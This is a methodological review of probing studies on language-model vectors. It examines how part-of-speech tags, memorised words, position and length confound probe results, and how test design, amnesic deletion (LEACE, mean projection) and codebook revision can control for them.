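The table shows what share of the variation in the two components each input explained, averaged over the four datasets. The averages are calculated from the published scores. DeBERTa is a later variant of BERT, and both models have 12 layers.

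| Model and layer | Words without order | Tags in order | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 6 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, layer 6 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| DeBERTa, layer 12 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

Tags explained most of this variation in the middle layer of both models. In BERT's last layer, which Bei and colleagues probed for narrative labels, the clusters were easier to predict from unordered words than in the middle layer, and tags did better than words by only 0.10 in macro F1 on average.

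In the most striking case, every hidden expression in the dataset referred to a person, and the main division among them was grammatical. In BERT's layer 6, tags explained 88% of the variation in the first component, while words explained only 15%. Schuster and Hegelich found that one visible cluster contained only hidden words followed by an apostrophe, as in a possessive.

In another dataset, the hidden nouns had three meanings. Tags predicted the division into two clusters almost perfectly (macro F1 of 0.98), but unordered words did nearly as well (0.95). Since the words and tags around each meaning are correlated, this result cannot show which of them shaped the vectors.

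A tag sequence also shows how many words come before and after the hidden one, which complicates the comparison. In many settings, position alone scored at least half as high as the tags. BERT's last layer also grouped the hidden words in the tweets by whether they came at the end of the sentence. A researcher who uses a long window for a part-of-speech baseline should therefore also run a position-only baseline.

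These classifiers use only tags, but they predict coarse features of vectors instead of human labels, and their input excludes the hidden word's own tag. The results show that word-class patterns are prominent in the vectors, but not how much of any probe's score comes from those patterns.

### Memorised words in edge-probing datasets

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) looked for a different shortcut, memorisation. They examined 17 datasets for ten tasks, most of them standard in edge probing, and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. If *Google* is always labelled "organisation" in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test by remembering the word.

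They defined three memorisation heuristics. The strictest counts a test item as solvable if it occurs in the training data with only one label. The other two guess among the possible labels, either in proportion to their frequency in training or with equal probability.

The strict heuristic solved 97% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank, but only 3% of the items in a dataset of relations between nouns. The 97% figure seems too high if it covers only words with a single tag, since common words such as *that* have several. It may include any word that had the right tag somewhere in training. The other two heuristics' scores are also puzzling, because guessing with equal probability beat guessing by frequency on 15 of the 17 datasets.

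Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the solvable items from each test set and measured how much the probes' accuracy fell. They probed the top layers of BERT, RoBERTa, and copies of both with random weights. The table gives the results for linear probes on BERT. The scores on the full test sets are calculated from the published drops.

| Dataset | Solved by strict heuristic | Pretrained: all items, remaining items | Random: all items, remaining items |
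|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn) | 97% | 97%, 83% | 66%, 25% |
| Chunking | 90% | 93%, 81% | 67%, 50% |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 87% | 97%, 88% | 83%, 54% |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 71% | 93%, 88% | 51%, 36% |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32% | 73%, 68% | 51%, 44% |
| Difficult pronouns (DPR) | 29% | 51%, 48% | 50%, 50% |
| Relations between nouns | 3% | 56%, 55% | 23%, 22% |

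Accuracy fell further on the random model in 11 of the 17 datasets. In four of the other six, the strict heuristic solved few items or the filtered scores hardly changed. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that probes on random models depend more on memorised words, and that biased datasets largely explain why earlier studies found such models competitive. The table supports the first claim better than the second, since the linear probe on pretrained BERT was already 31 points ahead of the one on the random model on the full Penn Treebank test set.

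Filtering itself also causes part of the wider gap. A probe on a random model has little to use besides word identity, so removing the items that word identity solves is bound to lower its accuracy. This resembles the mistake of deleting every token that a part-of-speech baseline gets right. The 83% for pretrained BERT is more informative than the 58-point gap, because it shows that the model helps a probe tag words that a lookup would get wrong.

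None of the three heuristics uses part-of-speech tags, so filtering by them leaves the part-of-speech confound in place. Penn tags renamed as narrative roles would easily pass this test (first row of the table). For chunking, the tag-only F1 score of 90.5 from 2001 suggests that tags could account for much of BERT's 93%, although the F1 score counts whole phrases and BERT's score counts tokens.

The choice of items matters for named entities too. CoNLL-2003 includes ordinary words, labelled "O" for "not an entity", so part-of-speech tags can predict many of its labels. Wang and colleagues dropped the non-entity label and used their probe only to distinguish people, organisations and locations. Nearly all of these are names, so the coarse tag does little to tell them apart.

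Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question probes based on minimum description length, which measure how briefly the labels can be encoded once the vectors are known. For a simple probe with $p$ parameters, $n$ examples and labels $D$, they use an approximation of the form

$$L(D) \approx -\log P(D \mid \hat{\theta}) + \frac{p}{2}\log n$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ stands for the best-fitting parameters. They point out that the second term is the same for pretrained and random vectors. But the first term, which measures how well the probe fits the labels, still differs, so the total remains a meaningful comparison.

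### Metaphor within a single word class

Metaphor is a useful test case because the label can change while the word and its tag stay the same. *Won* is literal in *The Allies won the war* and metaphorical in *We won the argument*. In *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022) trained probes to make this distinction on four English datasets. They used a BERT with random weights as their baseline and did not report a tag-only classifier. But two of the datasets contain only verbs, so coarse part of speech cannot separate literal from metaphorical uses in them.

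| Dataset | Word classes | Random BERT | Pretrained BERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | Nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs | 74.9% | 88.3% | 13.4 |
| VUA POS | Nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs | 65.9% | 80.3% | 14.4 |
| VUA Verbs | Verbs | 66.0% | 78.3% | 12.3 |
| TroFi | Verbs | 67.3% | 68.6% | 1.2 |

The two VUA datasets come from the same corpus, so they allow a rough comparison. Restricting the data to verbs reduced BERT's advantage by only two points, and this drop may be due to the smaller training set (9,176 examples instead of 21,036). The tag VERB cannot explain any of the 12-point gain on VUA Verbs, because every target word there is a verb. Finer tags for tense, or the tags of neighbouring words, could still explain some of it.

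Results on TroFi show that holding part of speech constant does not remove other shortcuts. The dataset covers only 51 verbs, and the probe on the random model probably learned which of them are usually metaphorical. The probe did barely better on the pretrained model.

In the mixed datasets, Aghazadeh and colleagues made half of all examples metaphorical, so always guessing one label scores 50%. But they did not balance the labels within each word class, so a probe can still benefit from telling verbs and nouns apart if verbs are metaphorical more often.

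They also trained probes on English examples and tested them on Spanish, Farsi and Russian, using the multilingual model XLM-R. Accuracy was 76% to 84%, compared with 50% to 53% for a random version of the model. Remembering English words could hardly produce this result, but word class could explain at least part of it, because a multilingual model may represent verbs similarly in different languages. Repeating the test on verbs alone would show how much of the accuracy depends on word class.

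Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that VUA Verbs was the best training set for TroFi, apart from TroFi itself, because both datasets contain only verbs. The evidence for this is slight, since probes trained on VUA Verbs reached 59.7% on TroFi and those trained on LCC, which mixes word classes, reached 59.5%.

### Constructions that share a tag sequence

In *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) studied the English comparative correlative, as in *The more, the merrier*. They searched a large web corpus for sentences with two suitable comparatives and grouped the results by their full sequence of part-of-speech tags. Sentences with the same sequence tended to be either all genuine examples or all look-alikes, so to save time they labelled whole sequences, which meant that the tags determined the labels.

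Weissweiler and colleagues then made sure that no sequence occurred in both the training and test data. This prevents a probe from relying on exact sequences it has seen, but the probe can still generalise from similar ones. Probes on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa were at least 80% accurate from the middle layers on. They did not compare these probes with a classifier trained on the tags, which would have been an especially strong baseline here.

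Their artificial dataset instead controls for words by using the same ones in a different order. It contrasts *The harder the two cats fight*, which can begin a comparative correlative, with *The harder two fight the cats*, which normally cannot. The order of the tags also differs, so a baseline with a window of tags could separate the two patterns perfectly.

Weissweiler and colleagues also tested directly whether the models understand the construction's meaning. They stated a rule such as "the taller you are, the faster you are", added that one person was taller than another, and had the model fill in the comparison that followed. None of the three models did better than chance. A researcher with only the probe scores could easily have overestimated how well the models understood the construction.

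Scivetti and Schneider came closer to probing meaning with the form held constant. They trained probes on the noun-*to*-noun construction to distinguish succession (one thing after another) from juxtaposition (two things side by side), with look-alikes as a third class. Both meanings have the same three part-of-speech tags. A classifier given only a static vector for the noun had an average recall of about 0.54 on the two meanings, so the noun itself provides some information about the meaning. The probe's results stabilized with as few as 25 training examples.

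### A control probe built from words with the same tag

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal et al.) tests whether models with better syntax probe scores also make better grammatical choices. The two could correlate simply because some models have better vectors in general. To control for this, the paper uses part of speech to construct a probe that should benefit from good vectors but not from syntax.

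For each of 32 models, the study trained three syntax probes on sentences from the Penn Treebank. The first transforms the model's word vectors so that the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence tree. The second does the same with a more constrained transformation, and the third predicts each word's head. The study measured the models' behaviour with BLiMP, which has 67 tests covering 13 grammatical phenomena. Each test has 1,000 pairs of sentences, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

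For every pair of words in a sentence that shared a fine-grained tag, the control probe had to use the model's vectors to predict the distance between the two words' static vectors. Comparing nouns only with nouns keeps the difference between nouns and verbs out of the task. But part of speech may still have some influence, because if two determiners typically lie closer together than two nouns do, a probe can predict better by knowing which class a pair belongs to.

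None of the syntax probes predicted the models' accuracy across BLiMP as a whole. The one apparent link was with anaphor agreement, the choice between *Mary hurt herself* and *Mary hurt himself*, where both distance-based probes predicted accuracy (p = 0.019 and p = 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons).

Adding the control probe's score to the regression did not remove this link; the p-values rose only to 0.040 and 0.005. The control also did not improve the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues still think the link is probably spurious, because the control probe significantly predicted a different phenomenon, irregular forms such as *broke* and *broken*. A single correlation for a syntax probe is weak evidence if a probe designed to ignore syntax can also predict a grammatical skill.

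That argument is reasonable but indirect. Irregular forms have to be learned word by word, so a probe for information about individual words might well predict them for a good reason. A stronger reason for caution is that the 32 models are not independent. They include four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5, and related models may share both probe scores and grammatical strengths. The control therefore made the anaphor result less convincing without refuting it.

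Agarwal and colleagues also compared probes with model behaviour sentence by sentence. For difficult cases of subject-verb agreement and similar phenomena, they checked whether the probe found the connection between words that seemed to matter for the model's choice. In three of four tests, the probe's success matched the model's in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

### Simple rules outside grammar

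Simple baselines have been just as informative for labels other than part of speech. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) compared probes with classifiers based on text statistics, using questions in seven languages. In English, Japanese and Korean, probes of the multilingual model Glot500-m outperformed these classifiers by 10 to 20 percentage points at recognising the type of question. In Arabic, a set of decision trees trained on the text statistics reached 97.4%, while the best probe reached 85.7%. A study of only one of these languages could have found either the probes or the baseline to be better, depending on the language chosen.

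*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied long, incorrect solutions to maths problems by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some of these solutions contain a step after which the model almost never reaches the right answer. The researchers located this step by sampling many continuations, then tested whether probes could find it from the model's vectors.

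Their baseline ignored the vectors and the text. For a solution with $L$ steps, it predicted the step

$$t = \text{round}\big(f \cdot (L-1)\big)$$

where $f$ is one fraction fitted on other problems. This works fairly well because the decisive step tends to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through.

In one evaluation on the smaller model, two probes scored below this length rule in all 20 runs, across two kinds of input and five random seeds, even though one of the probes had been trained on about two thirds of the test solutions. Another probe, trained directly to locate the decisive step, came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases on average, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

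These failures do not show that the vectors lack the information. The pointing probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the solutions. When only one of them was right, it was the probe about half the time. Subhnil and colleagues also averaged the predictions of five such probes, and the average beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. Conditional probing, with the rule's prediction as the baseline, would measure what the vectors add to the rule better than subtracting the rule's score from the probe's.

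They also suspect that label errors lowered the probes' scores, because they estimated the decisive step from at most 16 continuations at each point. They set a minimum margin in advance, which is a useful precedent for part-of-speech baselines. A probe had to beat the best baseline without vectors by 0.05 AUROC to count as using information from the model. Their probe for whether an answer was correct scored 0.81, against 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier based on eleven features of the text, so it did not meet the margin.

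### Where the results agree and where they clash

The studies all show that chance is too low a baseline for judging a probe. Part-of-speech tags, memorised words, position or length often account for much of a probe's performance, and which of them matters depends on the dataset. These simple baselines do worst where the same word or tag can take different labels, as with verbs that only sometimes denote events or are only sometimes used metaphorically.

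How much pretraining adds in those cases varies by dataset. VUA Verbs and TroFi both contain literal and metaphorical verbs, but BERT's advantage over a random model was ten times larger on VUA Verbs. When Aghazadeh and colleagues cut both training sets to 3,838 examples, the advantage was still 15 points on VUA Verbs and 4 on TroFi, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference. The choice of verbs and the annotation rules are more likely causes.

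Comparisons with random models also give conflicting results for part of speech itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than random copies, whereas Ray Choudhury and Kalra found a large advantage in the top layer even before filtering. The results of a random baseline evidently depend on details of the set-up, so it is a poor substitute for a baseline based on tags.

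Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that pretrained models do encode grammatical knowledge. Despite the apparent disagreement, this is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that syntax probes give little information about a model's grammatical choices, because the first result concerns what a probe can decode and the second concerns what the model does.

The missing part-of-speech-only scores would be easy to obtain. OntoNotes has part-of-speech tags as well as labels for named entities, semantic roles, coreference and phrase structure, and probing studies have used all of these annotations for years. A researcher could train the baselines for all four tasks without annotating any new data.

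## Test data and interventions that take part of speech away

A part-of-speech-only baseline estimates how much of a probe's score could come from part of speech alone. A stricter approach is to design the study so that part of speech doesn't help the probe. Researchers can choose test words whose tags don't reveal the label, edit the sentences, delete part-of-speech information from the vectors, or rewrite the codebook. Most published examples of these designs had a different purpose, such as separating grammar from word meaning, so they need adapting.

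### One word, two labels

Many English words, such as *walk*, can be nouns or verbs. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, used such words to find out what a model's vectors contain beyond a general representation of the word and a general representation of its class. They averaged the vectors of each word $i$ in each class $c$ and split every average into four parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

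Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ is what the word contributes in both classes, and $\beta(c)$ is what the class contributes for all words. The remainder, $\gamma(i,c)$, is specific to that word in that class. An invented example with a single number per average shows how this works:

| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| *walk* | 1 | 7 |
| *talk* | 5 | 7 |

The overall average is 5, and verbs average 4 points higher than nouns. If the effects of word and class were additive, the gap would be 4 for both words. It is 6 for *walk* and 2 for *talk*, and $\gamma$ accounts for the difference.

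Houghton and colleagues applied this to six GPT-type models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the deepest layer, the word accounted for 19% to 36% of the variation in individual vectors. The difference between nouns and verbs that was shared across words accounted for at most 3%, and the part of that difference specific to each word accounted for 3% to 8%. Most of the rest depended on the context.

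They then trained a separate linear probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The word itself contributes the same thing to both uses, so it cannot help the probe tell them apart. They also deleted the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. The table gives the average accuracy for the largest model in each family, and the results for a second distinction, between nouns used as subjects and nouns used as objects.

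| Distinction | BabyLM 1.3B | Pythia 1.4B | Labels shuffled within each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Subject or object | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.52 |

In the invented example, deleting the shared gap of 4 leaves the verb uses of *walk* 2 points above its noun uses, and the verb uses of *talk* 2 points below its noun uses. A probe for one word can use the remaining gap, even though the two gaps cancel out across words. Deleting a single "noun direction" to control for part of speech therefore leaves much of that information in place.

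Some of the accuracy may come from neighbouring words, since nouns often follow *the* and verbs often follow *to*. Houghton and colleagues tested this by predicting the word-specific part from the preceding word's vector, which explained 8% to 21% of it, but this range is for averages over many uses of a word. Running the same probe on the preceding word's vector would measure more directly how much context contributes to the 0.94.

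### Holding the tag fixed and varying the concept

To test for a concept, a researcher can reverse this design by picking one tag and collecting words that occur with that tag both inside and outside the concept. In training, the researcher subtracts each word's average vector, giving both labels equal weight. In testing, the researcher uses words the probe has never seen and checks how often it ranks a word's "character" uses above the same word's other uses. A linear probe adds up contributions, so the word's own contribution is the same for both uses and cancels in the comparison.

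The shared direction now has to stay in, because a concept should look similar across different words and only a shared direction can carry over to new ones. Houghton and colleagues deleted it because they wanted to study what remained. The tags of neighbouring words can still reveal the label, so the study also needs a baseline that uses a window of tags.

The main drawback is the amount of data required. Houghton and colleagues started with 706,323 tokens and required at least ten uses of a word in each class. Only 78 words qualified for the noun-verb comparison and 49 for the subject-object comparison. Concepts can be even harder to balance. In the news corpus described in *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events* (2016), *because* signals a cause in 40 of its 43 occurrences and *and* in 5 of 1,045, so neither word would qualify. Of the seven causal words in the *Pride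 and Prejudice* data, only *for* has at least ten causal uses.

Prepositions are more promising, because existing corpora already label their meanings. *PASTRIE* (2021), a corpus of Reddit posts, uses a scheme with 50 meaning classes for prepositions and possessives. *DirectProbe* (2021) has already studied BERT's vectors for single-word prepositions labelled in a similar way. Keeping only the tokens tagged ADP would give a dataset in which a preposition's own tag can't help predict its meaning. But the classes don't match "space" exactly. In a sentence about updating computers from XP to Windows 7, *from* is labelled a "source" and *to* a "goal", although no place is involved.

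Researchers can also write the contrasts themselves. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, gave models stories about unusual characters, such as a peanut in love. The models came to treat the peanut as a living being, though not as fully as people do. The study tested the models' behaviour, but the same stories would suit a "character" probe, since *peanut* is a noun whether it names a character or a food. Results from odd invented stories may not carry over to ordinary fiction.

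### When word meaning points the wrong way

It takes less work to train the probe on ordinary data and change only the test data. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) did this for subjects and objects in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*. The words alone suggest that the chef did the chopping, which is right for *The chef chopped the onion* but wrong for *The onion chopped the chef*.

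They trained probes with one hidden layer on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences, with a separate probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2. To sort the test nouns, they used a probe on the models' context-free word vectors. A noun counted as typical if this probe predicted its role correctly, and as atypical otherwise. They also swapped the subject and object in treebank sentences to make pairs with exactly the same words. The results for BERT were as follows:

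| Test nouns | Context-free vectors | Lower layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Correct by definition | Accurate | Accurate |
| Atypical | Wrong by definition | Often wrong, with gradual improvement | Accurate |
| Swapped pairs | Same answer in both sentences | Answers begin to differ | Accurate in both sentences |

The atypical nouns show that the lower layers mostly reflect which role a word usually has. Most nouns in real text are typical, so the average over all test nouns is high in every layer. Looking only at that average would suggest that even the lowest layers represent grammatical role.

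Some of the improvement on atypical nouns could be an artefact of selection, because they were chosen as the nouns that one probe gets wrong. That probe necessarily scores zero on them, and almost any other will do better. The swapped pairs avoid this problem because Papadimitriou and colleagues chose them by grammar alone. They also retrained the probes on sentences scrambled so that no word moved more than two places. Accuracy on atypical nouns was then close to chance, so a word's rough position in the sentence is not enough to classify them.

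The swap does not remove part-of-speech patterns. Both sentences about the chef have the tags DET, NOUN, VERB, DET, NOUN, so a rule that labels the noun before the verb as the subject gets all four nouns right. This is not a problem when the label is "subject", because word order is part of what makes a noun the subject in English. For a label such as "character", the swap would leave the confound in place.

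The sorting step is easy to adapt, however. Without any new annotation, a researcher can divide the test tokens by whether a part-of-speech-only baseline predicts their labels correctly, and report the probe's score on both groups. A probe that copied the baseline would score zero on the tokens the baseline gets wrong.

### Nonsense words in real sentences

A more drastic design removes word meaning. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* replaced words with invented ones that had the same fine-grained part of speech, so the sentence trees did not change.

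The researchers tested two probes, both trained on normal sentences, on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The perceptron probe predicts which words are directly connected in the tree. Its score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the nonsense sentences, though with BERT it still beat the best simple baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe predicts the number of steps between words. The researchers scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances and compared it with a baseline that knows only the length of the sentence:

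| Model | Lead over the baseline, normal sentences | Lead, nonsense sentences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

GPT-2 did worst, scoring 0.580 on the nonsense sentences, just below the 0.584 of a rule that connects each word to the next.

This experiment tests the opposite confound, in which a probe for grammar succeeds by using meaning. The results suggest that both probes relied on meaning to some extent. The size of the effect is uncertain because the probes had never seen vectors for invented words and may have done badly for that reason alone. The researchers say that a fair test of the models would require training the probes on nonsense sentences as well, but that they did not have enough invented words to do this.

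The same materials could test the part-of-speech confound for a semantic label. If a "character" probe works almost as well when every common noun is a nonsense word, the meaning of those nouns contributed little to its score. The probe may still rely on more than tags, since the verbs in *The wug smiled and sat down* show that the subject is probably a character. Its score on the nonsense sentences therefore needs to be compared with a tag-only baseline's score on the same sentences.

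### Negatives that match in form

In the studies above, the researchers changed the words. Another option is to give each positive example a negative one that looks as similar as possible. Weissweiler and colleagues tried this for the comparative correlative (*The more, the merrier*) with two patterns:

| | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | *the*, adverb in *-er*, *the*, number, noun, verb | *The harder the two cats fight* |
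| Negative | *the*, adjective in *-er*, number, verb, *the*, noun | *The harder two fight the cats* |

The verb has to work with and without an object, which limits the choice of verbs. The study used different adverbs, numbers, nouns and verbs for training and testing, and added phrases before, between and after the two halves of the construction. It also balanced the two classes for sentence length and the position of the construction, and trained the probes only on the shorter sentences. From the third layer on, all three models' vectors separated the two patterns, DeBERTa's almost perfectly.

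The order of the tags is enough to separate the two patterns. Even a count of the tags would help, because *harder* is an adverb in the positive pattern and an adjective in the negative one.

The negatives from real text were less closely matched to the positives. Weissweiler and colleagues collected 9,710 positive sentences but only 533 negative ones from a web corpus. The probes beat chance on these sentences even in the lowest layers, which the researchers attribute to differences in vocabulary.

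To rule out part of speech, a negative example needs the same sequence of tags as the positive one. For example, *in the garden*, *in the evening* and *in the mood* all have the tags ADP, DET, NOUN, but only the first describes a place and fits the narrative label "space". A probe on the vector for *in* could not use the tags within the phrase to tell them apart. It could still learn that *garden* goes with "space", so no noun should occur in both training and test data. The resulting dataset is narrow, and success on it is only weak evidence that the probe would recognise places described in other ways.

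### Deleting part of speech from the vectors

A researcher can also change the vectors instead of the text. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses part of speech when it predicts words. They train a linear classifier to predict the tag, delete the directions it relies on, and repeat this until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common tag. They then check how well BERT can still predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

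When BERT could see the word it had to predict, its accuracy was 94.1%. Deleting the distinctions between 12 coarse tags reduced this to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% for random directions. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for the control. Words from small, closed classes suffered most in the hidden-word test:

| Word class | Before | After deleting coarse tags |
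|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 78.0% | 4.3% |
| Determiners | 82.3% | 16.6% |
| Pronouns | 70.3% | 33.2% |
| Verbs | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| Nouns | 42.9% | 34.3% |

BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, such as *rotate* instead of *and*. These results suggest that BERT uses part of speech, a stronger conclusion than a normal probe can support.

However, the method deletes more than part of speech. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing the coarse tags meant deleting 264 directions, while removing the 45 fine tags meant deleting 585. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that delete less. Mean projection deletes one direction per tag, which runs from the average vector of the other words to the average vector of words with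 that tag. LEACE, a related method, is mathematically guaranteed to leave no linear information about the tags. The table gives BERT's accuracy when it could see the word.

| Tags | Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy | Accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Repeated classifiers, original study | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| 12 | Repeated classifiers, new run | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
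| 12 | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| 12 | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 45 | Repeated classifiers, original study | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| 45 | Repeated classifiers, new run | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| 45 | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| 45 | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Deleting the coarse tags with mean projection or LEACE, which remove less unrelated information, lowered BERT's score by 4 to 7 points instead of 32. Most of the original drop therefore came from other information that the first method had destroyed. In the new run of that method with 45 tags, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion, so that comparison is not evidence that BERT uses fine-grained tags. The results for mean projection and LEACE are evidence that it does, because random deletion of the same size had almost no effect.

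Even a precise method deletes information that merely correlates with part of speech. Suppose each vector is $x = T\,u + C\,v$, where $T$ is 1 for pronouns, $C$ is 1 for characters (both are otherwise 0), and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The concept has a direction of its own. Mean projection deletes the line between the average pronoun and the average of all other words:

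$$E[x \mid T=1] - E[x \mid T=0] = u + \big(P(C=1 \mid T=1) - P(C=1 \mid T=0)\big)\,v$$

In the invented 1,000-token text from the baseline's worked example, 90% of the pronouns but only 7.5% of the other words are characters. The deleted direction is therefore $u + 0.825\,v$, which contains nearly as much of the concept as of the tag. Each word then has one remaining coordinate:

| Word | Remaining coordinate |
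|---|---|
| Pronoun, character | 0.13 |
| Pronoun, not a character | −0.64 |
| Other word, character | 0.77 |
| Other word, not a character | 0 |

Before the deletion, characters and other words were a full unit apart along $v$, but afterward the smallest gap between them is 0.13. Real vectors vary from one use of a word to the next, so a gap this small could easily disappear. A researcher might then conclude that the probe had relied on part of speech, even though the vectors had marked characters separately.

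To check for this risk, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tag back to the model and retrained its output layer. With coarse tags, accuracy rose to 97.3%, slightly above the original. This suggests that the missing tag caused most of the damage, although retraining with extra information also improves the unaltered model by 3 to 4 points.

To test for a confound, a researcher would delete part-of-speech information and retrain the "character" probe on what remains. If a linear probe still does well, it is using something beyond the linear differences between word classes. If it does poorly, the test is inconclusive, because the deletion may also have removed the concept. Even good performance would be hard to interpret for a probe with a hidden layer, since neither method removes non-linear traces of the tags.

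The deletion must also apply to the layer that the probe reads. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points because the model had largely restored the information.

### Rewriting the codebook for "causality"

If the codebook creates the confound, changing the codebook is the most thorough solution, but it also takes the most work because someone has to annotate the text again. The narrative label that most needs this change is "causality", since all 25 of its tokens are conjunctions, adverbs or prepositions.

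Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell (2017), in *The BECauSE Corpus 2.0*, offer a good model. They define causal language as any construction that presents one event, state, action or entity as promoting or hindering another, as long as at least one word signals the link. That word can be a verb, noun, adjective, adverb, preposition or conjunction. In doubtful cases, annotators ask questions such as these:

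- Could a reader now answer a "why" question about the effect?
- Does the cause come before the effect?
- Would the effect have been just as likely without the cause?
- Can the sentence be rephrased with *because* or *causes*?

The rules exclude verbs that also name the result, such as *kill* and *convince*, because otherwise the label would apply to most of the verbs in a text. The table shows these rules applied to phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*. The old labels come from Bei and colleagues, and the new ones are suggestions.

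| Phrase | Word class | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***therefore** you must visit him* | Adverb | causality | causality |
| *what an establishment it would be **for** one of them* | Preposition | causality | others |
| *What a fine thing **for** our girls* | Preposition | others | others |
| *his presentation at St. James's had **made** him courteous* | Verb | not causality | causality |
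| *he had **made** a tolerable fortune* | Verb | not causality | others |
| *Is that his **design** in settling here?* | Noun | not causality | causality |

The rephrasing question settles the inconsistent treatment of *for*, because neither exclamation gives a reason. It also casts doubt on Bei and colleagues' example of causal *for*. They highlight the *for* in *impossible for her to introduce him*, but the one that gives a reason comes later, in *for she will not know him*.

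The two uses of *made* are even more useful because they are the same form of the same verb, a few lines apart in the novel, and only one is causal. To collect such contrasts systematically, annotators should record every word that could have been causal but failed the questions. Dunietz and colleagues marked 583 such non-causal uses alongside 1,803 causal ones.

Published figures from a German corpus suggest how well this approach works. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2020), in *A New Resource for German Causal Language*, adapted the scheme and labelled 4,390 uses of 159 verbs, nouns and adpositions that can express a cause:

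| Word class | Uses | Causal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 932 | 735 | 79% |
| Nouns | 1,178 | 817 | 69% |
| Adpositions | 2,280 | 1,111 | 49% |

The best rule based on these word classes labels verbs and nouns causal and adpositions non-causal. It classifies 2,721 uses correctly, for an accuracy of 62.0%, compared with 60.7% for always guessing "causal". Its macro recall is 0.63, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Word class therefore helps a little in predicting the label, but these three classes could hardly explain a probe's 90% accuracy on this dataset. Word identity could explain much of it, because the examples cover just 159 different words, so some of those words should appear only in the test set.

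Labels based on meaning are harder to apply consistently. Two of Dunietz and colleagues' annotators marked the same sentences and agreed on which words were causal with an F1 score of 0.77. In the German data, however, most disagreements about verbs concerned the type of cause. The annotators disagreed on whether a verb was causal in only 53 of 912 cases, so a yes-or-no label may be reliable enough for a probing study.

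Asking annotators two separate yes-or-no questions, one about time and one about cause, would also help. The narrative codebook allows one label per token, but words such as *since* and *after* can express time and cause together. Of the 718 expressions of time that Dunietz and colleagues marked, 255 were also causal. If annotators have to choose one label, they may fall back on a habit such as calling every conjunction "causality", which would bring the confound back.
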